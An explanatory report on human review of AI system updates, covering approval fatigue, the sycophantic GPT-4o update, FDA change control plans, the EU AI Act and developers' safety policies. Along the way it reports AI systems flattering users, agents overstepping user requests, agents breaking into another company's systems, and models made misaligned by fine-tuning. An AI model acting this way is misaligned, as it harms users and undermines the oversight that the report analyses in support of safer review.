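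Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their real work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines the bias in pathology, describes the evidence on whether time pressure makes it worse as ambiguous. Even without the bias, a hurried reviewer can miss things because she reads less.

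### Approving agents' actions

Some evidence comes from companies that ask users to approve an agent's individual actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding assistant's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

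Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The company also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command.

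These decisions were about single actions, and people make them in seconds, often from a line of code. When Claude Code shows users a plan for a whole task, they reject 39% of plans. Some may have wanted a different approach rather than spotted a danger, but the same people don't approve everything they see. Reviewing an update is probably closer to reviewing a plan, provided that the operator isn't getting forty updates a day.

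### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reviewers can also do their job reasonably well and still fail to stop a bad update. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The model had become *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

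Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the approval gate relied partly on a measure also used in training. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's tests for new releases didn't measure it either.

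OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because users liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody identified the fault, because the tests didn't measure it and the testers couldn't say exactly what bothered them. But OpenAI also had a warning and didn't act on it. A sycophancy test would have helped identify the fault, but the company also needed a rule for how much an expert's doubt should count when no existing test covers it.

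OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It planned an extra stage for volunteers to try some versions early. Willison (2025), who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers.

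That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, blocking every update that makes them uneasy would stop a lot of useful work. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, it would probably have been best to delay this update for a few days. The testers could have used that time to collect the conversations that bothered them, and someone might have recognised the pattern.

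### What a reviewer adds to the test scores

A reviewer who had seen only OpenAI's test results would have had no reason to object. More generally, let S be the test scores and D the decision of a reviewer who knows nothing else about the update. Then

P(bad | S, D) = P(bad | S).

If a reviewer approves every update that passes the tests, her approval adds no information beyond the test scores about whether an update is bad. If the tests pass 10% of bad updates, 10% still get through. If she also tries each update herself and catches half of the bad ones that the tests missed, only 5% get through.

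A reviewer can still be useful without new evidence, because test scores don't determine how to weigh one result against another. The Argonne team leaves such trade-offs to its experts. This is a good use of a person's authority, but it doesn't make the tests better at finding faults.

### Ways to improve review

The most obvious improvement is to show reviewers what will change in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products ask for approval and finds that most show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Plans and line-by-line comparisons of old and new files are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, 31 of which involved requests that users couldn't properly judge. For example, a request to run a script called `setup.py`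 looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

Showing a reviewer only an update's new wording, without examples, is like showing them a raw command. The head of support would learn more from ten customer conversations that the current version and the candidate handle differently, with the two answers side by side. The ten should include the largest differences and some chosen at random, and the proposer shouldn't choose them. This seems likely to help, but none of these studies tested it on updates to a learning system.

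An operator can test her reviewers by planting bad updates among the real ones. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because workload, missing information or a badly placed gate can weaken it. Anthropic's experiment was one such test. The software has to ensure, as it did there, that approving a planted item has no effect.

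Suppose the shop plants 20 bad updates over a month and the head of support catches 16. Her measured detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The exercise also takes five hours of her time. Even so, it could quickly reveal a serious problem, such as a reviewer who catches only 3 of 20. The planted updates need to resemble the failures the shop fears. If they are all obviously absurd, a high score will be weak evidence that she can catch a bad refund rule that looks plausible.

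A second reviewer would double the time needed, from 10 hours a day to 20 in the shop's case. As with automated checks, the benefit depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is. The reviewers should therefore decide separately, ideally from different evidence. One could read the change and the conversations behind it while the other tries out the candidate. Most operators would have time for a second review only on their riskiest updates.

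Reviewers also need to be able to refuse updates without suffering for it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target counted merged pull requests, so every refusal lowered a colleague's score. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Holding reviewers accountable for the quality of their decisions, rather than punishing them for delay, may improve review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine's work more.

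One proposal is to test whether people understand what they have approved. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and development and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. The team wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. Auditing a sample takes much less time than checking everything, but nobody has shown that the audits work.

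Automated screening saves the most time. If it correctly removes half of the shop's 40 daily updates, the head of support needs only 5 hours to review the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the tired testers caught only 6 that it missed. But commands that delete files are easier to screen than updates whose harm may appear only in use. Screening also removes the obvious failures and leaves reviewers with the subtle ones, which people are worse at catching.

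### Should a person approve every update?

*Universal approval* requires a person to decide on every update. When there are too many updates for reviewers to handle, one alternative is *risk-based approval*, in which a person reviews only the updates that could do the most harm and the rest go through after automated checks.

The argument for universal approval is mainly about authority. A person decides on every change and can answer for the decision, and a proposer can't avoid review by making a change look minor. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They add that approval without understanding means nothing. The experiments on learning agents also show why trusting first impressions is risky. For instance, the workflow of writing three drafts and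 selecting one looked harmless but made an agent much less safe.

Supporters of risk-based approval reply that a person who has stopped paying attention has no real authority. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents take low-risk actions freely, ask before risky ones and never take certain others. It also proposes an easy way to undo mistakes, so that people don't have to catch everything in advance. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes scientific software that works roughly like this. An agent can edit files in the user's own project without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could loosen its own permissions. Both papers deal with actions, but the same idea applies to updates, as in Soni's rule that stricter settings can take effect automatically.

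Asking people fewer questions doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and people decided on the other ten, including the seven that went beyond the request. They blocked 53.9% of the seven.

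A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that overstepped. Most had chosen "ask me" rather than "always" or "never", and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overstepped. Eighteen decisions may be too few to tire anyone, and Yan assigned some of the third group without randomising. The study is still evidence against assuming that attention saved on minor decisions will go to the important ones.

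Whether risk-based approval is worth it depends largely on how well the operator can tell in advance which updates are dangerous. Suppose the head of support classes 10 of her 40 daily updates as high-risk. She could give all 40 a 12-minute review, or spend 30 minutes on each of the 10 and on 6 of the others chosen at random. Both take 8 hours. Assume that a 12-minute review catches 40% of bad updates and a 30-minute review 70%, and let h be the share of the potential harm that comes from the updates she classed as high-risk. Risk-based approval prevents more harm if

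0.7h + 0.7 × (6/30) × (1 − h) > 0.4,

which means that h must be above about 46%. If she can pick out the quarter of updates that carry at least half the danger, she should concentrate on those. If her classification is little better than guessing, h will be near 25%, and she should look at everything briefly. The detection rates are invented, but she could estimate her own by planting bad updates and timing the reviews.

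Universal approval makes reviews shallower and slower, and may leave an operator formally responsible for updates she barely read. With risk-based approval, most low-risk updates take effect before she has a chance to stop them. Some of those will be misclassified, and many small ones can add up to drift. The rule that sorts updates by risk also becomes one of the most important parts of the system, so a person should approve every change to it. Where the law requires human oversight, the operator may not be free to choose between the two approaches.

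The head of support could also limit how many updates the proposer submits. At 15 minutes each, she can review 32 in an eight-hour day, or perhaps 25 if she has other work. She would lose some improvements, but she would still have time to read each submitted update properly and decide whether it takes effect.

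## What laws and developers' safety policies require when a system changes

The online shop's head of support can mostly decide which updates need her approval, because few laws restrict changes to an ordinary support assistant. A company that makes software for reading X-rays or ranking job applicants has less freedom.

Lawmakers have three main ways to handle a product that changes. They can require approval of each significant change, allow advance approval of a defined range of changes, or let the company decide and give it continuing duties, such as monitoring the system and reporting accidents.

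| Approach | Who decides | Evidence required | Outside the permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each significant change | Usually a regulator, but sometimes the maker, after a formal assessment | A new application or assessment for the changed system | The maker can't lawfully sell the changed version until it has approval |
| Advance approval of a range of changes | A regulator approves the range, then the maker applies it | Planned changes, tests and pass marks, then results for each change | A significant change needs its own approval |
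| Continuing duties | The company that makes or uses the system | Monitoring, records and regular reviews | The company has to correct the system or withdraw it, and may face a penalty |

US rules on medical devices combine individual approvals with advance ones, and the EU's AI Act has elements of all three approaches.

### Medical devices: approving a plan instead of each update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most higher-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. The manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrains its software every month could therefore need twelve FDA decisions a year.

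In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts, which the FDA (2024) defined in an earlier edition:

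- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains step by step how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the plan and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The 2024 edition also says that, for a fair test, the test data must not have been used in training and should generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data.

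Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags adults' chest X-rays showing a possible collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. Its plan allows retraining on images from two more brands of X-ray machine. The protocol requires a test on 400 new X-rays with a collapsed lung and 400 without. The lower end of the 95% range must be at least 88% for the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that are flagged, and at least 80% for the share without one that are left unflagged.

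The retrained software detects 372 of the 400 collapsed lungs (93%, range about 90% to 95%). It leaves 348 of the healthy lungs unflagged (87%, range about 83% to 90%). Both results pass, so the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA again. If the software had detected only 352 collapsed lungs, the range would have been about 84% to 91%. The plan wouldn't cover that release, and hospitals would keep the current version.

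Next, the manufacturer retrains the software on children's X-rays and wants to sell it to children's hospitals. Even if the new version scores 95%, the manufacturer has to make a new submission, because the plan covers new machines, not new patients, and the FDA has never considered the risks to children. It would generally also need a new submission to lower the 88% pass mark, because that changes the plan itself. Some smaller changes never needed the FDA's permission, and the manufacturer only has to keep records of them. The current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

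A plan like this permits many updates without a new regulatory decision on each. It can also permit updates that no person at the manufacturer approves, because the guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that involve a human decision. The protocol determines whether the process includes a human approval gate.

The fixed pass mark limits drift. With 400 cases, a version has to detect about 91% of collapsed lungs to pass, so a series of updates could lower the test result from 93% to about 91% but no further. The pass mark doesn't limit drift in anything the protocol leaves out.

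The FDA's guidance is only a recommendation, but the statute and the authorisation bind the manufacturer. The statute lets the FDA require performance standards for changes made under a plan, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring and in some credit decisions. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amended dates for these rules are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

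A vendor might develop a system that ranks job applicants and learns from which ones recruiters invite to interview. Under the Act, the vendor is the *provider* and the employer that uses the system is the *deployer*.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. A recruiter can therefore ignore a bad ranking, but Article 14 doesn't give her a say in how the model is later updated. Its strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act doesn't require similar approval for updates.

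An update can still violate Article 14. If a new version drops the explanations that recruiters need to judge a ranking, the recruiters can no longer oversee the system properly, even if its rankings are more accurate.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. If the hiring system wrongly ranks graduates of one university near the bottom, recruiters rarely look at them and almost never invite them. Training on the missing invitations then reinforces the wrong ranking. The provider has to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and deal with any loops that remain. It could, for example, show recruiters some applicants chosen at random. But Article 15 doesn't require anyone to approve each thing the system learns.

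Article 43 of the EU AI Act comes closest to an approval gate. A provider has to put a high-risk system through a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation.

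Suppose the vendor documents that the system will adjust its weights monthly, and that its error rates for men and women will stay within 3 percentage points of each other. An automatic update within those limits needs no new assessment. An update that widens the gap to 8 points is outside the plan and probably affects compliance, so it would need one. An update that makes the system recommend which employees to dismiss would also need one, however accurate the recommendations are, because it changes the system's purpose.

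This resembles an FDA plan, but the vendor has much more control. For hiring and most of the other uses that the Act lists, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment without a regulator or an outside body. It therefore sets the permitted range of changes, decides whether that range complies, and later decides whether an update falls within it. Authorities can check its work afterwards and impose fines. The documentation has to describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements, so a promise that it "will improve over time" is unlikely to be enough.

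None of these articles requires a human to approve every update, and a person's approval does not replace the assessment. Even if the vendor's head of product carefully reviews and accepts the dismissal feature, the system still needs a new assessment before anyone can lawfully use it.

Other articles add continuing duties. The provider must monitor how the system performs after sale and report serious incidents. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the instructions for use and tell the provider about risks it finds.

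### Banks: independent validation

US bank supervisors mainly rely on continuing duties. For fifteen years, the standard text was SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. It recommended that banks have each model validated by people who did not build or use it and had no stake in whether it passed. It also recommended that banks validate material changes and review every model at least once a year. Each bank made these decisions itself, and supervisors examined how well it made them.

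This independence should spare validators the pressure to approve that He and colleagues found among reviewers at a software company. Under the 2011 guidance, validators were also supposed to have enough standing in the bank that others would act on their objections.

The supervisors replaced this guidance in April 2026. The revised guidance bases the depth and frequency of validation on each model's risk, and it does not cover generative AI or AI agents. It is not binding, but supervisors can still act against a bank that manages its risks unsafely.

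If a bank's fraud-detection model retrains every night, validators can't study all 365 versions a year. They would probably validate the retraining process, set limits on how far results may move, and review any version that exceeds them. This is close to a predetermined change control plan, except that the bank approves its own plan. But the revised guidance doesn't cover an agent that answers complaints and rewrites its own instructions. The bank could sensibly apply independent validation to the agent anyway, but it would have to work out for itself what that involves.

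### What AI developers must do

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a few binding duties when a model changes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Each developer defines what counts as substantial, but it must explain in its framework how it decides this and keep to that definition. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

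The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both sets of rules. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Those grounds could include further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, riskier uses, or a serious incident.

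OpenAI will also decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. Comparing a model with its last report, rather than only with the previous version, helps catch drift. But any one exception is enough to skip the update, so a model with the same abilities but weaker refusals might not get a new report at the six-month check.

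Six months is also a long time for a system that keeps learning. A developer that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, would produce about 870 versions between checks. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but the framework doesn't require them every time.

### What AI developers have promised

Other rules for reassessment are voluntary. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A system that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. When it published its governance framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond what the law currently requires.

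The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. The second trigger suits a system that changes gradually, because it doesn't depend on any single update being large. Since February 2026, the policy has instead relied on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also explain how the model affects the report's analysis. Anthropic has more room for judgement than under the 2025 version, because it decides what "significantly more capable" means.

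OpenAI made a more demanding proposal on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for frontier AI for now, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

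IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader, would review each run's safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected training run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate training data or grade other models, so that they can remove its influence.

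These gates apply to training runs, not to every change to the weights. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a company deploys the model internally or externally. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, supports the proposal but would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

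That criticism of vetoes seems right. Three executives with the same deadline may have the same reasons to approve, much as two automated checks can make the same errors. Reviewers from outside the chain of command are more likely to object when the executives don't.

By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to others. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI, which is both the developer and the operator, made such a refusal with GPT-6.1 Astra.

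OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This should make a weak safety case harder to hide. However, the arrangement gives less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, which was the same access that employees have.

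Safety cases would be difficult to apply to a system that never stops learning. No group of executives could review a new case for every version of a model that changes as often as Composer. Instead, a developer would have to argue that its whole updating process is safe within certain limits, and write a new case when it wanted to go beyond them. The FDA's plans work this way, but for software with a narrow purpose and clear test results. The changes that might occur in a general-purpose model are much harder to list in advance.

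Voluntary rules also put the company that follows them at a competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited this disadvantage from its September pause when it called for industry-wide standards. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to pause too, but the argument is sound because a developer is more likely to refuse a risky update if its competitors face the same rule.

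### When a customer's use changes a supplier's model

These policies are easiest to apply when one company builds a system and controls every change to it. Many businesses instead rent a model from a supplier and add their own instructions, memories, tools or adapters. Goemans and colleagues argue that this makes a developer's tests before release less informative, because the developer can't foresee everything its customers will build. They suggest that developers test what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and that governments also regulate the finished systems, the companies behind them and the cloud services they run on.

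Contracts vary, but authority over changes usually divides roughly like this:

| Change | Operator | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Supplier | The supplier, and the customer only while the old version is available |
| The customer edits prompts, memories or skills | Customer | The customer, though the supplier's terms may forbid some uses |
| The customer trains an adapter on the supplier's service | Customer | Either company, since the supplier can decline to run it |
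| The system learns automatically from the customer's use | Unclear unless the contract names someone | Whoever can switch the learning off |

The last case is the hardest. Suppose a company builds a symptom checker on a rented model and sells it to a hospital. The symptom checker saves nurses' corrections as memories. In many of these corrections, nurses note that it sent a young patient with chest pain to the emergency department unnecessarily. After six months, it fails to send a young woman who is having a heart attack.

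The supplier tested the model's weights, which haven't changed since. The manufacturer approved the memory feature but never saw these memories, and the nurses thought they were correcting individual answers. A decision at each company contributed to the failure, but nobody approved the update that caused it.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA recognises changes to prompts, retrieval and guardrails as well as to the model. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers might have to monitor the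 underlying model as well as their own. The paper creates no new duties. Under the existing rules, the manufacturer of the symptom checker would probably be responsible for keeping its device within the FDA's authorisation, and memories that change medical advice could easily take the device outside it.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider then has to cooperate and share information. If an employer deliberately retrains the hiring system on its own staff records and this affects compliance, the employer is responsible for a new assessment.

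It is less clear who "makes" the modification when the vendor's software retrains itself on recruiters' clicks. If the vendor planned for the change, it isn't substantial and the vendor remains the provider. If not, the most natural reading is probably that the vendor is still responsible, because it designed the learning process and the recruiters were only doing their jobs. But the text doesn't settle this, and an employer that ignored the vendor's instructions would be in a weaker position.

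Customers very rarely become the legal provider of the underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when a modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of training computing is

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 500,000 times fewer than the threshold. Yet Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 bad answers. The amount of computing, though easy to measure, is therefore a poor guide to how much a customer has changed a model's behaviour.

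Liability for harm is a separate question from who had authority over the update. A business is generally responsible to its customers for what its assistant tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The shop would likewise struggle to refuse a refund its assistant had promised on the grounds that nobody had approved the new instruction. Whether the shop could recover the money from its supplier would depend on their contract.

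The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injuries and damage to private property caused by defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it came from an update or another change within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A company counts as the manufacturer of a modified product if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market or into use. In the hospital's case, the argument would probably be about who controlled the memories.

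The hospital and the manufacturer could settle much of this in advance by contract. The contract could name the person who approves new memories, require notice before anyone changes the underlying model, and require that the old version stay available long enough to test the new one. It could also give the hospital a way to turn off learning without losing the assistant. A contract can't remove duties the law imposes or bind an injured patient, but it can ensure that somebody at one of the two organisations has the authority and the practical means to refuse an update.
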